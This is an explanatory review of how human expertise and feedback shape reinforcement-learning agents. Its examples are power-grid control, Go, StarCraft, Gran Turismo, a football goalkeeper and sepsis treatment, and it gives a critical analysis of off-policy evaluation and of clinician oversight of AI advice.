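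The adviser was one of the two researchers and could see the whole map. The researchers set the uncertainty artificially, without making the advice less accurate, so more certainty helped because the agent discounted good advice less. The experiment can't show whether stating uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice, which is the main reason to state it. The adviser also gave advice only once, before training. Dagenais and David say the method could accept new advice at any point, which would let engineers revise their opinions, but they did not test this.

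### Specialists who review a language model's scores

In a power grid, operators must meet demand cheaply while keeping voltages, lines and generators within their limits. They also follow rules that are hard to write as formulas. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, used a language model to score the agent's decisions against such rules during training. The agent's reward is

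$$r_t = \beta\,r_t^{\text{env}} + \alpha\,\Phi_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ covers costs and physical violations, $\Phi_t$ is the language model's score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The program requests a new score only at intervals and reuses the last one in between.

A specialist steps in when the scores look unreliable, for example after severe or repeated violations, a run of low scores, or a score that doesn't match what happened on the grid. The specialist receives a summary of recent decisions and can either replace the score or rewrite the scoring criteria. Rewriting the criteria is more efficient because it affects every later score.

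Tu and colleagues trained agents on two standard simulated grids, with 30 and 118 junctions, and tested them on ten simulated days:

| Training | Limits broken, 30 junctions | Cost, 30 junctions | Limits broken, 118 junctions | Cost, 118 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical reward only | 7.41% | 577 | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| With language model | 4.26% | 555 | 9.33% | 142,000 |
| With specialist review | 2.53% | 613 | 8.29% | 178,000 |

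Compared with the language model alone, specialist review reduced violations on both grids but raised costs by about 10 percent on the small grid and 25 percent on the large one. A grid operator might accept the extra cost for fewer violations. However, the reduction in violations on the large grid is about the size of the variation between test days. The researchers also used a fixed random seed with TD3, a learning algorithm that succeeded or failed depending on the random start in Gu and colleagues' 50 runs. Repeating the training with other seeds would show how much of the difference came from the specialists.

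Tu and colleagues don't describe the specialists or report how many reviews they carried out, so readers can't work out how much expert time the improvement took. The specialists reviewed the scores used in training, but the paper reports no expert review of the finished policies. On the large grid, the best policy still broke about one limit in twelve.

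## Games, with and without human expertise

On the simulated furnace and water tanks, the agent did about as well without guidance from a tuned controller as with it. Board games provide much stronger evidence against relying on experts. In Go, a program trained without any human games won 100 games to 0 against one that was first trained on human games.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The London company DeepMind began training AlphaGo with imitation learning, teaching a neural network to predict human experts' moves. It then improved that network through reinforcement learning and trained a second network to predict the winner. This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March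 2016.

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used no human games. It started by playing random moves against itself and repeated four steps:

1. A neural network takes the position and produces a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win.
2. A search program explores 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
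3. The program picks a move according to how often the search chose each one, and plays on until the game ends with a result $z$ of +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

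Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guess, which gives the network something better to copy. In a later, larger version, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055 and the network with search had 5,185. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 percent of games. Like the human expert in DAgger, the search supplies a better action in positions the agent reached by itself.

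After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

### One network design, two ways of teaching it

The 100–0 result doesn't show how much human games held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Two of the design changes each added about 600 Elo points. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict moves from a collection of amateur games. They then tested both networks on professional games:

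| | Trained on human games | Self-taught for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner (0.25 for always guessing even odds) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught network was worse at predicting a professional's moves but better at predicting who would win. According to one sentence in the paper, the human-trained network was also better at predicting winners, but the paper's table contradicts this. The training setup may explain part of the gap in predicting winners, because the researchers gave the human-trained network's winner predictions only a hundredth of the usual weight to keep it from overfitting.

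The human-trained network also never trained by self-play, so the comparison shows that self-play beats imitation, but not that starting from human games does harm. AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing for that harm, because it started from human games and then used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not have been why.

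AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later preferred variations new to professionals. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn. A Go teacher could have explained ladders in the first lesson, but the agent eventually learned them without one. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi as well as Go.

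### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks Go is one case of a pattern that runs through 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that when researchers build their own knowledge into a program, it always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses far more computation. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep making use of more computation, and AlphaGo Zero uses both.

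Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, a method that can use more of it will win. Deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

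He grants that human knowledge and computation don't have to conflict, but says that in practice they compete for researchers' time. This is persuasive for handwritten chess rules, which take years to refine, but less so for the demonstrations that start an assembly robot's training. Recording those takes little time, they feed a general learning method, and cheaper computation doesn't make a robot arm move faster.

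### Human judgement as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the argument to large language models, which learn mostly from human writing and human ratings. They expect human data to run short because developers have used, or soon will use, most of the sources that could improve a strong agent. They also argue that relying on human judgement limits how well an agent can perform.

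When an expert rates a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it, the reward reflects what the expert expects to happen. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement". If the expert underrates a good strategy, the agent gets a low reward for proposing it and never learns to use it.

Silver and Sutton recommend "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material. People can still supply these rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake they ate was tasty. An expert who has only read the recipe is predicting the result. Silver and Sutton would also let users' feedback adjust which measurements count, so that a small amount of human data could direct a lot of independent learning.

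The ceiling argument is convincing when an expert's opinion is the whole reward, but much weaker when the expert only helps the agent get started. In the airport simulator, the agent could surpass the volunteers who helped train it because its reward came from stopping the intruder. Silver and Sutton's own leading example, AlphaProof, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also started from human work, about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, and then generated 100 million more.

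They also acknowledge that the game-playing agents never moved from simulations with a single, precisely defined reward to open-ended problems. They warn that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says in the announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains agents without any human data.

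### What Go provides

AlphaGo Zero did get some knowledge from people. Silver and colleagues list the rules, an unambiguous scoring method, the grid layout and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board leaves the game unchanged. The rules probably matter most, because they let the search compute exactly which position follows from any move. A program can also determine the winner of every finished game without human judgment.

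Agents can also play games quickly. The three-day run played 4.9 million games, an average of about 19 per second. A robot arm that took ten seconds per attempt would need more than a year and a half of non-stop work to make that many attempts. No doctor could try out treatments on that scale.

### AlphaStar and the games it could not do without

DeepMind needed records of games played by people to master the video game StarCraft II, even though the game also has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it as often as the hardware allows.

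In StarCraft, each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of what the opponent is doing. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, has about $10^{26}$ options at each step, compared with at most 362 per turn in Go, and the win or loss comes only after thousands of actions.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why random exploration fails. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units might do better with aircraft, but it would have to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and learn to control them. Its first clumsy attempts would lose more games, so training would push it back to ground units. In the 20-choice task, partial progress gave an agent no information, but here it lowers the reward. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), there is almost no chance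 of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

Human games entered AlphaStar's training in several ways:

- Starting point: the agent first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent.
- Penalty for drifting: throughout reinforcement learning, the agent paid a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy.
- Strategy targets: the program picked a human player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, and sometimes gave the agent extra reward for following it.

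Vinyals and colleagues tested what each one added:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation starting point | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy targets as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent has a rating of 418. The agent trained without human games would be expected to lose to that opponent about four times in five.

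Reinforcement learning that started from imitation of human play scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Penalizing the agent for drifting from human play added another 380. Human play was therefore most useful as a continuing influence that kept the agent from abandoning strategies it had not yet mastered. In the driving simulator, by contrast, the weight on human steering shrank as training went on.

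These tests used one map and one match-up and stopped after 10 billion steps, so a longer run or better exploration might still work without human games. Silver and Sutton include Dota 2, another complex video game, among those that agents mastered through self-play. But Vinyals and colleagues point out that the Dota 2 agent relied on handcrafted rewards and some hard-coded parts, and played under simplified rules. People contributed their knowledge of the game through the design of the task instead of through recordings.

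The full version of AlphaStar trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The league was necessary because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and an agent that plays only itself can cycle through them forever. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 percent of ranked players, and the final agents were above 99.8 percent. The agents played anonymously, so opponents could not study them and prepare a counter-strategy.

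### Gran Turismo Sophy and the stewards

An agent that learns to win by playing against itself can't learn from those games what people consider fair. This became a practical problem in Gran Turismo, a PlayStation racing simulator. In its official competitions, stewards watch the races and penalize bad driving.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent built by Sony. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* explains that the agent could detect that it had touched another car, but not whether it was to blame or whether the contact was bad enough for a penalty.

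The obvious solution is to subtract from the reward for every collision. *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a summary of the research, explains that the agent becomes timid if this penalty is too high and dangerous if it is too low. Sony's team therefore added penalties for situations in which stewards usually blame the driver, such as running into the car in front.

A made-up example shows why one penalty may not be enough. Suppose a clean attempt to overtake is worth 3 points and leads to harmless contact half the time, while ramming the other car is worth 6 points and always causes contact. If every contact is penalized by $c$ points, no single value of $c$ can make a clean attempt worthwhile and ramming not, because the first requires $3 - c/2 > 0$, or $c < 6$, and the second requires $6 - c < 0$, or $c > 6$. With a penalty of 2 for any contact and another 5 for hitting a car from behind,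 a clean attempt is worth $3 - 1 = 2$ on average and ramming is worth $6 - 2 - 5 = -1$.

The fault penalties are still rules of thumb for approximating a steward's decisions. Sony AI adds that the agent's conduct depends on how well it handles opponents and which opponents it trains against. For example, an agent that has raced only against copies of itself could run into the back of a person who brakes earlier than the copies do.

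Sophy raced some of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in July and October 2021. *Training Champion-level Race Car Drivers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the research paper, reports that Sophy won two of three races and was "competitive" in the team score. But the human team won the July event 86–70. Sony's researchers then enlarged the network, adjusted some observations and rewards, and improved the mix of training opponents. Sophy's team won the October rematch 104–52. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards.

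Sony AI reports that the stewards gave the agents two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers one infraction. These are too few incidents to establish who drove more cleanly. Sony AI also says the agents' behaviour improved rapidly within a single week, and takes this as a sign of how small the difference is between racing hard and racing unfairly.

Stewards rule on a collision after watching it happen, so they do not fit Silver and Sutton's description of prejudgement. Their rulings are human judgements, but they are also consequences of what the agent did.

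### The football goalkeeper

Makers of commercial games often want an agent that plays believably, even if it could win more often by playing strangely. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, trained an agent to position the goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25. Players could beat the game's existing hand-coded goalkeeper too easily in some situations.

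A professional goalkeeper described the exercises that goalkeepers train with, and the researchers turned them into scenarios such as a lone striker running at goal. They asked how a real goalkeeper would act in each one and built the reward from the answers. The agent is rewarded for saves and for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, and penalised for jittery movement. Early agents had beaten the handwritten program fairly easily, but they moved constantly. Unlike a human goalkeeper, the simulated one never tires, so it doesn't have to save energy.

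The handwritten program also helped train the agent. At the start of each of three increasingly difficult phases, half the examples in every update came from recordings of the program's play. The researchers removed these recordings partway through each phase so that the agent could surpass the program. In a test without the recordings, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached a similar level.

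### From a failure to a new exercise

Once the main training is finished, professional goalkeepers and the studio's testers look for situations the agent handles badly. Each failure then goes through a loop:

1. The experts build a training scenario from the failure. They also add a test, so that later versions have to handle the same situation.
2. The researchers start with fresh networks and let the agent practise only the new scenario.
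3. Half the examples in each update come from this practice and half from all earlier training, so that the agent keeps its old skills.
4. The researchers merge the new experience with the old and move on to the next failure.

A round takes three to six hours, compared with 18 to 24 for the main training. Sestini and colleagues ran three rounds on especially hard failures and measured the success rate after each:

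| Situation | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last phase of main training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Failure 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Failure 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Failure 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Average | 33.0% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

The first two rounds greatly improved the agent in the situations they targeted, but round 1 eliminated what little skill it had on failure 2. In round 3, the agent gained 14 points on failure 3 but lost 11 on failure 2, so the average barely moved. Sestini and colleagues call the losses slight, which is fair for the main training but not for failure 2. They expect that no agent could do much better than 14 percent on failure 3, so a studio might have been wiser to stop after two rounds.

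Mixing in old experience helped. When the researchers repeated round 1 but drew examples at random from one combined store, the agent learned more slowly and ended at a lower success rate.

Before any of these extra rounds, the agent saved 73.46 percent of 2,000 test shots, compared with 65.58 percent for the handwritten program. The paper's text gives the difference as "almost 10" percentage points, but it is 7.9. An experienced player also faced both goalkeepers over 400 games without knowing which was which. The agent conceded in 25.25 percent of its games and the program in 29.10 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

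The handwritten program passed 94 percent of the experts' 344 tests and the agent passed 91.5 percent, though the studio had originally written the tests for the handwritten program. The agent also moved less smoothly than the program, even with the penalty for jitter. But the player found the agent "much more realistic", and a professional goalkeeper praised its positioning. Electronic Arts has since used the method in a released version of the game.

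## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records and checked by clinicians

An agent that chooses drug doses in intensive care has to learn from records of what doctors did and what happened to their patients. It can't practise by trial and error, as the goalkeeper agent could while conceding thousands of goals, because its mistakes could kill people.

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can be fatal. In septic shock, fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure, and over 40 percent of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors still disagree about how to balance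 the two. This is useful for a learning program because the records then include similar patients who received different treatments.

### How the AI Clinician learned from doctors' decisions

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced an agent called the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it using records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital:

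1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group is a state.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state, were discharged or died. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
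5. A planning program used these counts to find the best action in every state. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

| Level | Fluids over four hours | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 50 ml | Up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 ml | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 ml | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 ml | Over 0.45 |

The planning step calculates the value of each action from the transition probabilities $T$:

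$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

If an action led straight to discharge 80 percent of the time and to death 20 percent of the time, it would be worth $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 60$.

The agent uses the doctors' past decisions as demonstrations and picks the recorded treatment that seems to lead to the best survival, even if another was more common. The team, which included clinicians, also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive and their decisions would have been misleading examples.

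Komorowski and colleagues then tested the agent on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. It recommended less fluid than the doctors had given, and it recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, while the doctors had used them 17 percent of the time. Its estimated score was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

Ignoring the discount, a policy under which a fraction $m$ of patients die scores $100 - 200m$, so a score of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8 percent would die, compared with the 16.4 percent hospital mortality in these records. Halving deaths from sepsis just by adjusting two existing treatments would be a remarkable discovery, so it matters a great deal how the researchers arrived at the estimate.

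### Estimating the results of treatment that nobody gave

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do using data produced by another. The AI Clinician's evaluation used a method called weighted importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done:

$$w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

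Here $\pi_e$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, and $R_n$ is the outcome for patient $n$. If doctors rarely chose a treatment that the agent would always choose, the few patients who received it must represent everyone the agent would treat that way, so each gets a large weight.

Take five invented patients with three treatment decisions each, and an agent that always follows its own recommendation:

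| Patient | Did the doctors match the agent? | How often doctors make each of these choices | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every time | 50%, 50%, 50% | 8 | Died |
| B | Every time | 50%, 50%, 50% | 8 | Died |
| C | Every time | 50%, 50%, 40% | 10 | Died |
| D | Every time | 10%, 20%, 50% | 100 | Survived |
| E | Not at the second decision | Irrelevant | 0 | Died |

The weights add up to 126, so the agent's estimated score is $(100 \times 100 - 26 \times 100)/126 \approx 59$. That corresponds to an estimated mortality of about 21 percent, even though three of the four matching patients died. If patient D had died too, the score would have been −100. With enough patients these chance effects average out, but long hospital stays make exact matches very rare.

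Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how few patients count towards the evaluation of a learned policy. They trained a similar sepsis agent on records from the same Boston hospital and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero and so counted towards the result. These 25 had stayed in intensive care for 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for a typical patient. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted.

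Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming their agent would follow its recommendation only 99 percent of the time. This helps less than it seems to, because if the other 1 percent is spread evenly over the remaining 24 actions, a single disagreement still makes a patient's weight more than 2,000 times smaller than a match on an equally common action would.

### How bad policies can look good

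Gottesman and colleagues also scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. With one common version of importance sampling, it appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. That estimate relied only on patients who had received neither treatment, and they were mostly less ill to begin with.

Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful unless the records show how sick each patient was. Severity of illness is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors also act on things that may never reach the database, such as how a patient looks. No statistical test can prove that the records contain everything that mattered. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether anything important is missing.

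Their own agent tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The agent had almost no examples of such patients going untreated, so it estimated that this rarely tried option might work better. A clinician can see at once that this is wrong, but the agent's score doesn't show the error.

Komorowski and colleagues also cited as evidence for the AI Clinician that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Plotted against the difference between the actual and recommended dose, mortality forms a U. Gottesman and colleagues found the same shape for their own agent, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the curves were indistinguishable. Most dose levels are tiny compared with the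 highest doses in the records, so patients whose doses were far from almost any recommendation had usually received very large doses, and such patients are usually very ill. The U shape is therefore poor evidence that the recommendations were good.

An agent's advice for a given patient could also depend heavily on arbitrary differences in how patients were sorted into groups, which served as the agent's states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting agents matched the first one on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 percent.

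Three of the five creators of the AI Clinician helped write this critique. They also contributed to *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which concludes that hospital records are most reliable for refining what doctors already do. Policies close to current practice match the treatment of more patients in the records, so researchers can evaluate them better. The drawback is that the agents whose benefits are easiest to check also change treatment the least.

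### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), who were outside the team, made a harsher critique in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They tried to recreate the agent and published one patient's treatment as an example. For many hours, the patient's average blood pressure was below the recommended target of 65, yet their version of the agent advised no treatment.

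Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that Jeter and colleagues had built a different agent, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. The patient was also unusual, since the doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours without increasing the vasopressor much. The reply is fair, because one patient treated by a re-creation is little evidence of how the original would behave.

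Other objections apply to the original agent:

- **Time steps.** A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The record for that step may then show normal pressure alongside the drug, and the agent could learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise with the available data.
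- **Reward.** Jeter and colleagues say an agent rewarded only for survival can't learn how the drugs affect blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answer that trials have found no difference in mortality between different pressure targets, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen survival. This is a good argument for using survival, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning from one number at the end of a long stay.
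- **Evaluation.** The doctors' score includes patients who died despite good care, whereas the agent's score largely ignores patients whose treatment it would have changed. Komorowski and colleagues respond that a disagreement gives little information regardless of who was right. That is correct, but it also means the evaluation is weakest exactly where the agent proposes something new.
- **Never treating.** In the original study, a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models the team built. Komorowski and colleagues explain that only the healthiest patients count towards that score, and point out that their agent recommends more vasopressors than doctors use. So the agent isn't simply withholding treatment. But the patients who match its recommendations could still differ from the rest in ways the records don't capture.

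Komorowski and colleagues also argue that the agent is safe because it chooses only among treatments doctors gave fairly often. But in their own data, more than 5 percent of doctors' decisions matched the recommended action in only 513 of the 750 states. If doctors choose the recommended action 5 percent of the time, only about one patient in 8,000 will receive it three times in a row.

To check the transition counts, the team simulated 2.5 million patient stays under the doctors' policy. The predicted mortality was 22.47 percent, and the actual mortality was 22.5 percent. The close match shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors, but not that it can predict what would happen under the agent. Komorowski and colleagues didn't claim that it could, and they described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They called for prospective testing, which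 means following new patients instead of analysing old records.

### Hazards defined by doctors

Doctors may not agree on the best dose for a patient with sepsis, but they can agree that some doses are dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used this to improve the AI Clinician. Expert clinicians worked with the team over several rounds to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. The team then counted how often doctors had made each hazardous decision in 984,269 recorded time steps:

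| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 steps |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 steps |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 steps |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% of 9,409 steps |

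Pressure in the central veins is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little circulating fluid. The blood pressures are averages over the heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury.

The original agent made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the four situations, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the agent, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the definitions of a hazardous decision. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty was meant to change the best policy.

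| Who decided | Hazardous decisions | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | |
| Original agent | 20,079 | −7% |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 | −12% |

Retraining removed only about 6 percent of the original agent's hazardous decisions, even though the experts had defined exactly what to avoid. This may be partly because patients on both sides of a threshold can fall into the same state and so get the same recommendation. A rule that blocked the doses involved would have removed all of these decisions, but it would also have blocked those doses for patients who needed them.

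Some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate. Patients left with low blood pressure tended to be less ill in other ways, so doctors may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Conversely, Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure in patients with a brain haemorrhage. The records don't show which decisions were mistakes, so the comparison can't establish that the agent is safer than a doctor.

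The team also estimated that the penalty reduced performance only slightly. The retrained agent scored 90, the original 99.5 and the doctors 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and 0 that half of the patients did. But 90-day mortality among the AI Clinician's Boston patients was 18.9 percent. The scores are not believable as estimates of survival, so they provide little evidence that the penalty barely affected performance.

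### What doctors do with unsafe advice

The AI Clinician is meant to advise doctors, who would decide whether to follow it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses, saw a recommendation, then chose again. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

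The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 percent for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. In about 6 of the 76 unsafe cases, the doctor did neither. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded 5 percent of the time.

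These were favourable conditions for spotting errors. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the doctors knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients. The share of unsafe advice was also high, at a third, which would be alarming in a real hospital. If only 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors reacted at the same rates, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations, but also about 284 safe ones. Doctors who found that most of their objections were unnecessary might start to object less often.

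Explanations may not help as much as designers hope. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) compared with 704 for safe advice. But they didn't look noticeably more at the four explanations shown with the unsafe advice, which included the most influential measurements and similar past patients. They later rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

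In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussed a sepsis case and were sceptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the first dose of fluid. They were more open to it for complicated decisions, such as the choice of vasopressor. Five clinicians are too few to represent the profession, but if the pattern is common, doctors will want advice most when they are least able to tell whether it is wrong.

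### OVISS: one decision instead of 25

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and may add a second one, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), studies an agent with the narrower task of deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin.

The task's design drew on clinical knowledge. The reward combines survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. The hourly steps and intermediate rewards address two of Jeter and colleagues' objections to the AI Clinician. The article describes the weights on the reward's parts as "predetermined", but its main text doesn't identify who chose them, and it reports no feedback from clinicians during training.

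The researchers trained the agent on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. In the outside hospitals, the agent's recommendations differed from what doctors did:

| | Doctors | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
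| Median norepinephrine dose at that time, micrograms per kg per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at that time (0–24) | 9 | 7 |

The agent's recommendations differ from doctors' decisions more in how many patients get vasopressin than in how early they get it, though most summaries of the study emphasise earlier treatment. When doctors' decisions agreed with the agent's, the odds of death in hospital were 19 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 27 percent), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. The odds of needing dialysis were also about half as high when they agreed. Three simple rules, including one that starts vasopressin once lactate passes a threshold, did worse than the doctors.

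The main result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave the five parts of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The benefit therefore depends partly on the reward weights, and the researchers don't explain in the main text where those weights came from. Among the 628 California test patients, the interval for the agent's advantage in reward ran from −48 to 129, so the agent may have done better or worse than the doctors.

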